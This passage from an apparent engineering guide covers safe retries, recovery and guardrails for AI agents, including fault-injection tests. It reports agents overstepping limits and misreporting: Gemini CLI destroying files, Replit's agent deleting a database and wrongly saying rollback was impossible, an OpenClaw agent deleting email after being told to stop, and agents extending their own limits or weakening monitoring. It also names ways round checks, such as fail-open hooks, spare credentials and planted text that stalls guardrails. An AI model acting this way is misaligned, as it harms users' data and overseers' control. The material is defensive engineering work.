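*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), the largest test of these remedies, ran nine models through tasks such as billing customers and announcing releases. The six simulated services sometimes lost a reply, carried out a request late or received it twice. At first, only 2 of the 11 kinds of write that could create duplicates accepted a key. After Li made all 11 accept one, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without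 a key or changed the key when they retried, for example by adding "-retry1".

### Asking the other system what happened

If the service doesn't accept keys, the harness can look for the payment in the bank's records before trying again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that such a check reduced duplicates in every setting tested.

Checking before retrying works when the original action has already finished. In Li's tests, the six strongest models did this and duplicated an action in only 0.5% of runs where just the reply had gone missing. When the original request was still in progress, they checked, found nothing, and retried, causing a duplicate in 56% of runs. When the network delivered a request twice, duplicates occurred in 74% of runs. A later check doesn't help in that case, because the first reply reports success.

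Waiting longer before the check solves the problem only if the delay has a known limit. If a service finishes every request within Δ seconds, and its records lag by λ seconds, the harness has to wait this long after sending:

*wait* = Δ + λ

If there is no limit on how late a request can take effect, any rule that eventually retries will sometimes retry too soon. In the simulation, late requests took effect after 90 seconds, and a harness that waited 120 seconds plus the documented lag avoided duplicates and finished the task in 99% of runs. When the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour achieved this in only 84% of runs. The hourly agent already waits that long between runs, but an empty search result at ten o'clock still doesn't prove that the nine o'clock payment failed.

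Agents can do harm when they wrongly trust a check. They duplicated actions less often when a service offered no way to look them up (13%) than when it did (28% to 31%), because without a lookup they usually asked a person. Automatic retries in the client software were worse, cutting the share of runs that completed every action exactly once from 72% to 50%, because they repeated requests before any error reached the model. The agents' reports are little help in finding duplicates, since in 90% of runs with a duplicate the agent reported the task as completed.

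Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, crashed a small agent runtime at chosen points and compared its records with a separate list of what had happened. Simpler versions repeated the action in 117 of 200 crash-and-replay trials, and the full version in none. When Xu switched off the step that checks with the other system, no action ran twice, but all 100 crashes between an action and its record stayed unresolved because the runtime could not determine whether the action had run.

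In trials that reused saved model responses, the full version handled about a seventh as many actions per second as one without safeguards. The slowdown would be a much smaller share of the total time for an agent that waits several seconds for each reply.

### When the outcome stays unknown

For a model call with an unknown cost, the harness could charge the maximum and continue, because overestimating did little harm. A payment has no such safe guess. Assuming it succeeded may leave the supplier unpaid, and assuming it failed may pay the supplier twice. The next run can use these rules:

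| What the next run finds | What the harness does |
|---|---|
| No record of the intention | Treats the action as never sent |
| A record marked "sending" and a key the service still recognizes | Sends the same request with the same key |
| No valid key, but proof that the action happened | Marks it as done |
| No valid key, but proof that it didn't happen and no longer can | Sends it again with a new key, if possible |
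| No valid key and no proof | Refuses to retry and asks a person |

Zhang's runtime follows the last rule and blocks automatic replay until there is enough evidence of the outcome. The block can be limited to the payment and any tasks that depend on it, so the agent can continue its other tasks.

Some cases will end in that last row however good the software is. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, simulated 37 interrupted tasks. A planning program and three simpler strategies could each confirm safe completion in 28, leaving nine unconfirmed. The researchers then put two language models in charge. The models safely completed 30 of 58 cases when given the planner's recommendation for each next step, and 9 of 58 when given the same evidence without a recommendation. That favors letting ordinary code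 work out the recovery steps, although the planner knew in advance every way the simulated services could behave.

### Checkpoints and replay

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints, snapshots from which an interrupted run can resume. According to *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), LangGraph saves a workflow's progress, Cline saves project files with the matching position in the task history, and E2B saves a whole sandbox, including running programs. None of them can restore the outside world, so a resumed agent may combine old records with a bank balance that has since changed.

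The double payment mentioned earlier occurred in a LangGraph workflow that Wu and colleagues attacked. After a user approved an invoice, a single step sent the payment and fetched the receipt. LangGraph saves a checkpoint only when a step finishes. By interfering with the receipt, the attacker could interrupt the step after the bank had paid, and the restored workflow then paid again under the same approval. Putting the payment in its own step would shorten the time between the payment and the checkpoint, but a crash could still happen in that time.

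A key doesn't reliably prevent repeated actions after a restore if the model writes it. In a test reported in *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated bank rejected repeated reference numbers, but the restored agent made up a new number each time. The agent paid twice in all 10 runs with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. The test used one fairly small model, but the problem isn't specific to it, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt even with its randomness set to zero. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to rounding in the graphics processors, while MongoDB cites a competing explanation, the way servers group requests into batches. Under either explanation, a harness can't count on the model to produce the same request twice.

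Durable execution systems avoid repeating completed work after a crash. In the product described by Temporal (2025), the developer separates the workflow, the code that decides what runs next, from activities such as model calls and payments. The system records the result of each activity. After a crash, it reruns the workflow code from the beginning but returns the recorded results instead of repeating those activities. The workflow code must be deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same path when given the same results.

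Temporal gives the example of a travel-booking agent that books flights to Whistler in Canada and crashes before finding a hotel. If it started over, the model might choose Japan. With replay, the agent gets its recorded choice back and looks for a hotel in Whistler. Replay also saves money because the agent doesn't repeat the model calls it had finished.

*LogAct* objects that durable workflows assume a predefined course of action, which agents don't have, and that agents also have no predefined undo. Temporal answers that the model can choose freely as long as the system records each choice. This seems right, but it doesn't answer the objection about undo.

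Replay also doesn't solve the problem of the $500 payment, because it can only return results that the system saved. A payment inside an activity therefore still needs a key. Zhang notes that the proof of correctness for a similar system, Durable Functions, excludes calls to outside services because repeated attempts can produce visible duplicates.

A run can also fail to resume after a long pause. MongoDB describes runs that get stuck because someone updated the software while the runs were paused, and the new code expects a field that the old checkpoint lacks. The update appears to work, and the fault shows up only when an old run resumes. One remedy is to resume each run on the version it started with, except when a security fix is urgent. An access token issued for a few hours may also have expired during the pause.

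### Undoing an action

If the agent has paid twice, the harness can try to undo the extra payment with a compensating action, such as a refund. Database researchers developed this idea for long transactions. In a "saga", each step has a matching step that reverses it, and when a later step fails, the system runs the reversing steps for the steps already completed.

Compensation repairs the result but doesn't erase what happened. A refund can correct the balance, but the first charge may already have caused an overdraft. Li therefore counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate. Some actions can't be reversed, and Vanlightly's *Remediation* gives the example of an email that someone has read.

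A compensating action is an outside action too, so it can time out. If a refund gets no reply and the harness repeats it without a key, the refund may go through twice and leave the supplier with nothing. The compensating action therefore needs its own intention record. The harness shouldn't start it until the outcome of the original action is known, because refunding a payment that never went through would create a second error.

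The order in which an agent undoes steps also matters. Zhu and colleagues forbid undoing a step while something that depends on it exists or may still be on its way. If the agent has paid for a flight and then booked a hotel to match, it has to deal with the hotel before canceling the flight.

### Who may clear a halt

The agent that caused the problem is a poor choice for clearing the halt, because it will base its repairs on any false beliefs it holds. Vanlightly recounts how Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, failed to create a folder, believed it had succeeded, and moved a user's files into the missing folder one by one, which destroyed them. When asked to undo this, it looked for the files where it thought they were. In another case, Replit's agent deleted a production database and told the owner that a rollback was impossible, but the owner tried one and it worked.

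Ordinary code can clear a halt if it can test the condition that caused the halt. A halt caused by a daily spending cap can end at midnight, and a halted payment can proceed once the bank's records confirm the outcome. If the evidence is missing or contradictory, as with a damaged tasks file or a payment that nobody can trace, a person should decide whether to clear the halt.

For the missing payment, the harness should show the person the amount, the recipient, the time and the checks it has already run, then ask whether the payment happened. A "resume" button alone would leave that question open for the next run. The harness should save the answer with the person's name and apply it only to that halt, so that resolving the payment question doesn't also clear a halt caused by a damaged ledger.

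An approval to restart should also work only once. Zheng and colleagues tested a single-use approval to delete a customer's data. After the agent had used the approval, they restored the agent to a point before it had done so and redirected it to a different customer. A service that checked only the approval's signature accepted the reused approval in both attempts, while one that kept its own list of used approvals refused it. Records of used approvals and cleared halts should therefore be stored where a restore can't roll them back.

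Clearing a halt should let the agent run again without giving it more money to spend. Suppose each run has a $3 limit, and a supervisor restarts a failing run five times. If the spending count starts at zero each time, the six attempts can spend $18, nearly the whole day's budget, even though the daily ledger is correct. The restarted run should keep its old run ID and its counts of spending, steps and failures. If a person decides to give the job another $5, that decision should be separate from clearing the halt and have its own record.

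A restarting agent also has to check what earlier attempts left behind before it creates anything. The agent in the DN42 case did not do this and kept reapplying its template.

### A recovery pool that never refills

A run that can't get more tokens after a failure needs to reserve some in advance. Chen and colleagues reserve 10% of the run's total token cap for recovery. The whole run gets at most three recovery attempts, successful or not, however many subtasks fail. Recovery calls go through the same reservation and settlement as ordinary calls, but their unused tokens return only to the recovery pool. The pool never receives new tokens, because otherwise an attacker could get the agent more tokens by causing repeated failures.

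An interrupted subtask can apply for recovery if it has exhausted its budget, if the gateway has detected a loop or similar anomaly, or if a temporary fault such as a timeout has stopped it. The system then admits it only if all of these conditions hold:

- Evidence of the failure comes from outside the agent.
- Ordinary work has stopped, and the system has accounted for outstanding token costs.
- The system knows which outside actions took effect. It keeps those that succeeded and may retry those that never ran, but it doesn't repeat any with an unknown outcome.
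- The subtask, its prerequisites and the user's permissions are still valid.
- Tokens, attempts and time remain.

If an error keeps recurring, the system needs new evidence before it tries again. It then starts a new conversation from verified records, leaving out the text or errors that made the first one fail. Recovery ends when the budget pool can't cover another call, the third attempt is over or the run's original deadline passes.

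Chen and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.8-Flash on 127 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark where agents use tools to handle requests in areas such as airlines, retail and banking. They ran three attacks at four strengths each and compared the full system with a version that had the same guards but no recovery.

| Attack | Admitted subtasks completed | Recovery pool used | Tasks solved with recovery | Tasks solved without it |
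|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless text that stays in the conversation | 77% | 39% | 58% | 21% |
| Very large tool results | 81% | 19% | 64% | 23% |
| False timeout errors | 59% | 32% | 55% | 31% |

Recovery more than doubled the success rate under the first two attacks and used less than 4% of the total token cap in each case. The gain was smallest for false timeouts, where the agent often went back to repeating failed calls and the gateway stopped it again.

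These gains are relative to an agent that its own guards had stopped, so they mostly show how much of the damage caused by the guards can be repaired by recovery. An agent without guards sometimes did better than the full system. Under the strongest version of the first attack, it solved 57% of the tasks, compared with 43% for the full system, though it used more tokens. The experiment also didn't compare the recovery procedure with giving the interrupted agent the same number of extra tokens, so some of the gain may come from the tokens alone.

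The results depend on strong trust assumptions. The attacker can't tamper with the central software, the gateway or the usage records, and the system can always check the true state of an order or transaction. The results don't cover outside effects that nobody can observe. The false timeouts were also easier to handle than real ones, because the test software intercepted each call before it reached the tool, so nothing had happened and a retry was safe. The experiment therefore didn't test a case like the $500 payment, where the request may have gone through.

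## Guardrails that fail open or are bypassed

A guardrail is any check or limit meant to stop an agent. It can fail because it has a defect, because the agent's work never passes through it, or because the agent changes it. Operators often discover the failure late, since a broken guardrail looks like one that has had nothing to stop.

### Counters that go back to zero

Docker's *Budget* describes the limits in Docker's software for running agents. A developer can cap the cost, tokens or working time of a session, and the software stops the run when it reaches any cap. However, the software keeps the counters only in memory, so they return to zero if the server restarts, even if the session resumes with its saved conversation and cost totals. In a session with a $5 cap, the saved total may then be $4.90 while the counter that enforces the cap is at zero.

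Each new session also gets a fresh budget, so the hourly agent would need a per-run cap instead of a daily one. Docker acknowledges both limitations. A harness avoids them by loading its count from the ledger on disk and running the startup checks described earlier.

Docker's software rejects an agent's settings if they refer to a budget that doesn't exist, so a mistyped budget name can't leave the agent without a cap. However, calls to a model with no known price add nothing to the cost total, and the user gets only a warning. A token limit alongside the cost cap would still cover those calls.

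### Options that never take effect

A framework can accept a setting and then ignore it. In one case from Khan's catalog of budget overruns, a user set `max_retries` to disable retries after a timeout, but the software ignored it. Khan also cites reports that Pydantic AI silently dropped `thinking=False`, which should have turned off the model's hidden reasoning.

Khan's *token budgets catalog* includes a similar report about Aider, a coding assistant. Aider's limit on reasoning tokens had no effect on the model DeepSeek R1, which used thousands of these tokens before answering. A workaround hid the reasoning from the user but didn't reduce the number of tokens used.

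In other entries, the software miscounted the spending. LangChain's cost counter returned zero tokens and zero dollars for agents built with a function that LangChain recommended, so a cap based on that counter would never have stopped them. Another bug reported $0.012 for calls that cost about $0.05, because the code didn't recognize the model's name. With that error, a $20 cap would allow about $83 of spending. LangChain fixed both bugs.

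The harm from a dropped option depends on the default that replaces it. In Mastra, another agent framework, developers can supply a function that decides which tool calls need a person's approval. According to the release notes for version 1.38.0, the framework used to drop this function for some tools and require approval for every call. The extra approval requests are annoying but safe, and somebody soon notices them, as Saltzer and Schroeder argued about wrongful refusals.

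A harness can detect some dropped options by logging the request it actually sends and comparing the reply with the limit. If it allowed 8,000 output tokens and the provider reports 20,000, the harness should stop.

### Checks whose errors count as permission

Claude Code users can add hooks, which are checks or other actions that run at set points, such as before each tool call. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a hook script returns a number called an exit code when it ends, using 0 if it has no objection and 2 to block the call. Most other results let the call continue to the ordinary permission rules. This includes 1, the usual code for failure on Unix systems, so a check that crashes generally lets through the call it was meant to inspect.

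Since version 2.1.295, users can set `onFailure` to `"block"` for hooks that run a command or contact a web service:

| What goes wrong | By default | With `onFailure: "block"` |
|---|---|---|
| The script is missing | Call continues | Call blocked |
| The script crashes with code 1 | Call continues | Call blocked |
| The check times out, after 10 minutes by default | Call continues | Call blocked |
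| The web service is down or returns an error | Call continues | Call blocked |
| The hook's tool name doesn't match any tool | Call continues | Call continues |
| The script hits an error but still returns 0 | Call continues | Call continues |

The fourth row includes a web service that replies "403 Forbidden". To block a call, the service has to return a successful response that contains the refusal.

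The problems in the last two rows are harder to detect because Claude Code doesn't register a failure. For example, a hook for `mcp__memory` never runs because no tool has exactly that name. To cover all the tools on the memory server, the user has to write `mcp__memory__.*`.

One of Anthropic's own sample scripts illustrates the last row. It uses a program called `jq` to extract the shell command, then searches the command for `rm -rf`, which deletes files. If `jq` isn't installed, the script searches an empty string, finds nothing dangerous and returns 0. Anthropic tells readers to install `jq` first, but the script could also protect itself by blocking the call whenever `jq` fails:

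```
COMMAND=$(jq -er '.tool_input.command') || exit 2
```

The effect of exit code 2 also depends on when the hook runs. If a hook returns it when the model finishes responding, Claude Code keeps the model working. A budget check that runs at that point should therefore return `"continue": false`, which stops the agent.

Continuing after an error is a reasonable default for many hooks, such as those that format code or send notifications, but a hook that enforces a limit needs the stricter setting. On November 3, 2026, Anthropic added the same option for checks that developers write with its Agent SDK.

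### Work that never reaches the guardrail

An agent that can run shell commands can often read the files and environment variables of the account it runs under. If one of them contains a provider's API key, any program the agent starts can call a model directly, and the harness won't record the cost. Khan points out that code outside a client-side limit can always bypass it. A provider's own cap can't be bypassed this way, but it can't give each agent in a session its own budget or cover several providers.

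An agent with a spare credential can charge an account that nobody meant it to use. When a user's claude.ai login expires, Claude Code may continue with a second sign-in stored on the same machine, which bills a different account. Anthropic added a warning about this on November 6, but nobody will read it during an unattended run. Giving the agent only one credential, with its own spending limit at the provider, is safer.

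External programs cause a similar gap. Docker's software can pass work to an external harness, but its budget system doesn't control what that harness does. Even within one program, an agent may have two ways to do the same thing. Before version 2.1.314, hooks for Claude Code's `Bash` tool didn't cover shell commands that the agent started through the Monitor tool. On Windows, the separate PowerShell tool needs to be covered too. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation applies because a check on one route gives little protection if the agent can take another route unchecked.

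Sub-agents can together exceed a spending limit if each one gets its own copy of it. As Docker explains, an agent could then multiply its budget by starting more sub-agents, so eight of them could spend $40 under a $5 cap. In Docker's software, agents that name the same budget share it, and the model calls that summarize long conversations also count toward it. When Khan ran four sub-agents at once on a shared budget of five cents, they made 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls and spent four cents in total.

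To find uncounted calls, an operator can give the agent its own key and compare the provider's total for that key with the ledger every day. This won't reveal calls that the agent made with somebody else's key.

### A limit in the prompt is a request

If a limit exists only as a sentence in the prompt, no code checks the agent's actions against it. The model may follow the limit, but if it doesn't, the harness will still carry out the action.

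Ramp Labs' *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* tested how much such a sentence helps. Ramp sells software for controlling company spending, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. The researchers gave coding agents 50,000 tokens per task, showed them a running count in the prompt, and warned that the task would fail if they exceeded the budget. In more than 14,000 messages from several model families, the agents never mentioned the budget. Lowering their score for using more tokens didn't help either. Agents given a tool for requesting more budget never used it in over 5,000 turns.

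The agents' silence doesn't prove that the count had no influence, but their spending and success rates also barely changed. In Ye and Tan's experiment, agents used far fewer tokens when they had both budget updates and a lower limit on rounds, and the limit, which code enforced, now seems the likelier cause. But the two experiments used different tasks and models, and newer models may pay more attention to their budgets.

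An agent can also lose the instructions in its prompt. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces. The agent started deleting emails anyway. Willison describes screenshots in which she told it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., while it kept issuing commands. Fortune (2026) reports that Yue eventually ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent.

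According to Yue, her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the shortened conversation no longer included her instruction. Her posts and screenshots are good evidence that the agent ignored her, but the explanation is her own, and she was not sure of all of it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find and might have missed something. The extent of the damage is also unclear, since Fortune writes that the agent deleted her entire inbox and Windows Central writes that it deleted a large part of it.

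Both of Yue's safeguards were messages to the model, so neither could force the agent to stop. A harness could have held every deletion until she approved it, or used email credentials that didn't permit deletion. It could also have ended the run when she sent "stop", before the model took another action. Restoring the lost instruction after compaction, which a Claude Code hook can do, would help but would still rely on the model to follow it.

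The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. According to Yue, that inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so the testing never reached the condition that caused the failure.

### Agents that change their own limits

Some systems let the agent decide whether to raise its own limit. In another test by Ramp Labs, agents that ran out of tokens had to either approve more or end their work. They approved more 97% of the time when approval was the default and 79% of the time when the prompt was neutral. An agent has little reason to refuse, because stopping means failing its task.

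Letting a second model decide removes that conflict, but the second model may still decide badly. Ramp Labs tested six models on 100 stopped tasks, half of which would have succeeded with more tokens. Based on the state of the work, the models decided correctly in 49% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Misleading advice from a supposed colleague lowered their accuracy to between 6% and 52%. A second model can recommend an increase, but a fixed cap still has to limit the total.

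Agents have also changed limits without being given that choice. Lu, Lu, Lange and colleagues reported in *The AI Scientist* (2024) that their automated research system sometimes tried to extend the time limit on its own experiments. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had disclosed two cases in which agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them.

The process being limited must not be able to write the limit, the ledger or the halt record, but it may read them.

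On a single Linux machine, the simplest way to enforce this is with two user accounts. The harness runs under one, and the agent's tools run under the other. In this example, `harness` is the first account and `agent` is a group that contains the second:

```
chown -R harness:agent /srv/control
chmod 750 /srv/control      # agent can list files, but not add or delete any
chmod 640 /srv/control/*    # agent can read files, but not change them
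```

The permissions on the folder matter as much as those on the files, because anyone who can write to a folder can generally delete or replace the files in it. The harness must also start the agent's tools under the second account. Otherwise they run under the harness's account and can write to any file the harness can. An agent with administrator rights can still override these restrictions, so a gateway on another machine gives stronger protection.

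The rule also covers the scripts that perform the checks and the settings that switch them on. Anthropic's examples keep both in the project folder, where a coding agent usually works. Claude Code's file tools prompt for permission before they edit settings files. Nobody can answer the prompt in an unattended run, but since November 6 users can set the software to deny any call that would otherwise wait for an answer. Organizations can also define hooks centrally that user and project settings can't disable.

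Another recent change loosens permission checks. The agent can write "mods", which are plugins that run inside Claude Code. Since November 9, these turn on without asking the user in two of the more permissive modes. Tool calls made by mods also skip permission prompts, even when the user's rules require them. Rules that forbid an action outright still apply, so a hard limit should deny the action instead of asking for permission.

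### Testing that a guardrail stops the agent

The only way to know that a guardrail works is to create the condition it is meant to catch. This is called fault injection. It costs almost nothing if the harness talks to a stand-in for the model provider, a small local program that always asks for another tool call and records what each request would have cost. After every test, these totals should satisfy:

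*cost recorded by the stand-in* ≤ *total in the ledger* ≤ *cap*

If the first part fails, the ledger is missing some spending. If the second fails, the harness has committed more than the cap allows. This works only if the ledger's total includes reservations for calls in progress.

| Test | What to do | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Damage the file | Empty the ledger, cut it in half, delete it or replace it with yesterday's copy | The stand-in receives no requests until the harness has a valid ledger |
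| Kill the process mid-write | Stop the harness after each step of a save, then restart it | The harness finds a complete old or new version, and the totals still agree |
| Exhaust the budget | Set a cap of a few cents, start several sub-agents and restart the harness halfway | Requests stop within the cap and don't resume after the restart |
| Break the check | Rename its script, then make it hang | The harness blocks the next tool call |
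| Shorten the conversation | Run until compaction, then have the stand-in request a forbidden action | The harness refuses |
| Change the limit | Try to edit the cap and delete the halt record from the agent's account | The operating system refuses |

Killing the harness at random moments is a poor test of crash safety because it rarely interrupts a save. If a save takes 5 milliseconds and the agent saves every 36 seconds, a random kill will hit a save about once in 7,200 attempts. A test version of the harness should therefore stop itself after each step of the save. This test doesn't show whether the data would survive a power cut.

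For the hook test, Anthropic suggests asking the agent to run a harmless command such as `ls` while the hook's script is missing. With the strict setting, Claude Code should block the command. The budget test needs to check both whether the run ended and why, because Docker's evaluation tool can mark a run as passed even though the budget stopped it. The tool records the reason in a separate field.

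A harness that refuses everything would pass most of these tests, so an ordinary task should also run to completion.

Operators should retest guardrails after every update. *Cost Framework*, a guide to limiting agent costs, recommends this for LiteLLM after describing a bug in which the proxy didn't enforce individual users' budgets inside teams. Its test is to exceed the budget deliberately and confirm that the proxy rejects the next request. Claude Code also needs retesting, because releases in a single two-week period changed which actions require approval, which files the agent can edit without asking and what happens when a check fails.

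## What a stop can cost

If the hourly agent halts at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody clears the halt until 9 a.m. on Monday, it misses about 60 runs. Customers may wait all weekend for a reply because of a false alarm. A halt can also waste money the agent has already spent. If the harness ends the $2.87 run from the earlier example at step 29 without saving the conversation, the next run may have to spend another $2.87 to get back to the same point.

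### A cap reached between two steps

Suppose the agent has to correct an invoice by canceling the old one and then issuing a new one. Each step takes one model call, which reserves 24 cents and costs 13.5 cents. The agent has already spent $19.70 of its $20 cap.

| Step | Spent so far | With the reservation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the old invoice | $19.70 | $19.94 | Allowed |
| Issue the new invoice | $19.835 | $20.075 | Refused |

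The cap has worked as designed, but the customer has no valid invoice until at least midnight.

The harness could avoid this by reserving money for both calls before it allows the first. The total would then be $20.18, so the agent would start neither step and the old invoice would stay in place until the next day. But this requires a way for the harness to identify the two steps as a pair. It may be simpler to give the agent a single tool that does both, with no budget check between them. A crash could still interrupt the tool between the two steps, so it needs the intention records described earlier.

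A token cap can also act too late to prevent harm. tianpan.co's *The Budget Cap That Fires After the Action Already Shipped* points out that many systems check the budget only between model calls, so if one reply requests three tool calls, all three run before the next check. The post proposes a separate limit on irreversible actions. Under that limit, an agent might be barred from emailing a customer after using 80% of its tokens, but still be able to run a harmless search at 99%. The post offers no data, and its rule could also leave a task unfinished if the email is the last step.

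### Triggering the guardrail on purpose

Attackers can use a spend cap to stop an agent from working. Chen and colleagues consider attackers who may want to exhaust an agent's budget and interrupt its tasks, as well as run up the bill. The most expensive attack session that Zhang and colleagues priced cost $3.40. If the hourly agent reads email from strangers, six such sessions just after midnight would use up its $20 daily cap and stop its other work for the rest of the day.

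According to *From Shield to Target* (2026), text planted in a document can also trap a language-model guardrail in long reasoning that uses 13 to 63 times as many tokens as normal. One document can stall every agent that shares the guardrail. If the operator lets actions through when the guardrail times out, an attacker can use the delay to bypass it. A spending check in ordinary code isn't vulnerable to this attack, but an attacker can still use up the budget it enforces.

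### Two outages caused by unexpected data

On June 12, 2025, many of Google's cloud services failed because of a fault in Service Control, the software that checks each request's authorization, policies and quotas. According to Google's report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), Google had added a quota check without proper error handling two weeks earlier. Nobody had noticed the flaw, because the code ran only after a certain kind of policy change. When such a change arrived with blank fields, Google's database copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region.

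Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty code within 40. But in the largest regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all read from. Recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Knock-on effects lasted about seven hours, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*.

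Five months later, a similar fault hit Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites. A change to database permissions introduced duplicate entries into a file used to detect bots (Cloudflare, 2025). The file normally listed about 60 features of web traffic, and the software that read it had a limit of 200. When the file passed that limit on November 18, the newer version of Cloudflare's proxy crashed and returned errors to visitors.

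The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who blocked suspected bots so turned away many real visitors, while those who didn't use the score noticed nothing. Core traffic had largely recovered about three hours after the outage began, once staff replaced the file with an earlier version.

Neither company had deliberately chosen to halt. Their software crashed, and because every request had to pass through it, the crash had the same effect as a refusal. Both companies then decided that some of these checks should fail open:

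| | Google's plans after June 2025 | Cloudflare's changes by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When a check fails | Keep serving requests | Use the last-known-good configuration, then fail open or closed depending on the service |
| When settings change | Spread the data gradually, with time to catch errors | Release most changes gradually and reverse them automatically if problems appear |
| When software restarts | Wait a random and increasing time between attempts | No comparable change announced |

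Google didn't say whether it would also fail open for authorization, which could let in requests that nobody had approved. Cloudflare decides whether to fail open by asking if reduced service is better than none. It is for bot detection, because a few hours of unfiltered bots do less harm than an outage. Cloudflare also runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers, so a bad change reaches only one group at first.

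Failing open is also risky, because a system that continues on old information can fail when something important changes. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* reproduces a report on a network fault in July 2025. When a control device disconnected, the network failed open as intended, and customers noticed nothing. The network's layout then changed while it was still in its fail-open state, so it sent traffic along poor routes, which caused congestion and lost data.

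A stop mechanism can cause an outage. On December 5, Cloudflare used an emergency switch to turn off some test rules (Cloudflare, 2025). The software skipped the rules correctly but crashed when it looked for their results. The outage lasted 25 minutes and affected customers who account for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. A harness could fail the same way if it skips a halted task whose results a later step needs.

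These cases matter most to operators who run many agents, because one bad edit to a shared settings file can halt them all. It is safer to try the edit on one agent first. Operators also need access to the controls during a halt. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that the company's own security systems kept staff from tools they needed for the repairs. Google posted its first public notice about an hour late because the outage had also taken down its status page.

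### The case for continuing through errors

In *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing* (2004), Rinard, Cadar and colleagues argued that many programs should carry on after an error that would normally stop them. They studied memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space set aside for its data. Their compiler made programs discard such writes and use invented values for such reads. The values were a varying series of small numbers, because a loop waiting for a particular value might otherwise never end.

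"Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing" tested five widely used programs with known memory errors, including the Apache web server and the mail reader Pine. Versions that stopped at the first memory error were often useless. That version of Pine wouldn't start if the mailbox contained a message with a certain kind of sender field, and restarting it didn't help because the message was still there. The version that continued past the error let the user read all of their mail.

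Apache automatically replaced its crashed processes, but an attacker could keep it busy doing so. When several machines sent requests that triggered the error, the version that continued after the error served an ordinary visitor at 5.7 times the rate of the version that stopped at it.

Rinard and colleagues expected their method to work best when an error in one request has little effect on later ones. They considered it less suitable for programs where one error can spread through the results, or where it is convenient to stop and wait for help. They also warned that developers may fix fewer errors if the software hides them.

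An agent's errors can spread far because each action depends on the conversation and the saved state. An invented figure in the spending ledger would affect every later budget check. In experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, agents gave confident answers based on partial data, which also suggests that inventing missing values is a bad idea here.

The method suits the agent's incoming work better. If the harness halts whenever it can't read an email, anyone can stop the agent by sending a malformed one, much as one message disabled Pine. The harness should set that email aside, tell a person and continue with the others.

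### How caps affect task success

Chen and colleagues found that an agent with their budget and loop controls did about as well on ordinary tasks as one without them. With Qwen3.8-Flash, both agents solved 76% of the 127 test tasks, and with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the protected agent solved 86% and the unprotected one 83%. The controls changed token use by less than 2% with either model.

Under attack, the results depended on the method. The table shows the strongest version of each attack with the Qwen model.

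| Attack | Average tokens, unprotected | Average tokens, protected | Change in tokens | Change in share of tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless text that stays in the conversation | 274,700 | 212,800 | −22.5% | −14 points |
| Very large tool results | 912,800 | About 211,000 | −76.9% | −3 points |
| False timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | −5.1% | +5 points |

The protection was clearly worthwhile against very large tool results, where it saved about 700,000 tokens per task and success fell by only 3 points, or about four tasks. Against useless text, success fell from 57% to 43%. The protected agent used about 495,000 tokens per solved task and the unprotected agent about 482,000, so the guards saved money only because the agent got less done. They still limited the bill, which may matter more to an operator who can't afford an unexpectedly large one.

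The gain under false timeouts may be due to chance. With DeepSeek, the protected agent solved fewer tasks than the unprotected one under the strongest version of each of the three attacks.

The good results on ordinary tasks also depend on careful budgeting. Chen and colleagues set the budgets using 354 training tasks from the same five areas, starting from a level that covered 95% of the tasks in each. Most operators probably guess at a cap, which could interrupt legitimate work far more often.

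### Blocking one action and letting the run continue

A guardrail can raise an agent's success rate if it blocks a single bad action and leaves the agent free to try something else. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested this with simulated airline customers. The agent was given written rules about matters such as refunds, but its tools would carry out any properly formed request, even one the rules forbade. In 78% of the observed failures, the agent left the booking records wrong without any tool reporting an error.

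The researchers added four checks, which they call gates. Before the agent changes a record, a gate compares the proposed change with the database and one of the airline's rules. If the change breaks the rule, the gate blocks it and returns the reason to the agent. The gates are ordinary code and make no model calls.

With the older model GPT-4o mini, the gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, five for each of 50 tasks. A repeat with 750 runs gave almost the same improvement, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, solving 26% of the tasks in all five attempts, up from 8% without the gates.

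Most of the improvement came from one gate. The researchers checked each blocked change against the correct solution to the task:

| What the gate checks | Changes blocked | Correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a booking qualifies for cancellation | 161 | 161 |
| Whether the agent read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
| Whether a baggage change follows the rules | 42 | 2 |
| Whether the number of passengers stays the same | 9 | 9 |

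The baggage gate was wrong 95% of the time. In tests that removed one gate at a time, success fell only without the cancellation gate. An operator should therefore measure how often each check is right before relying on it.

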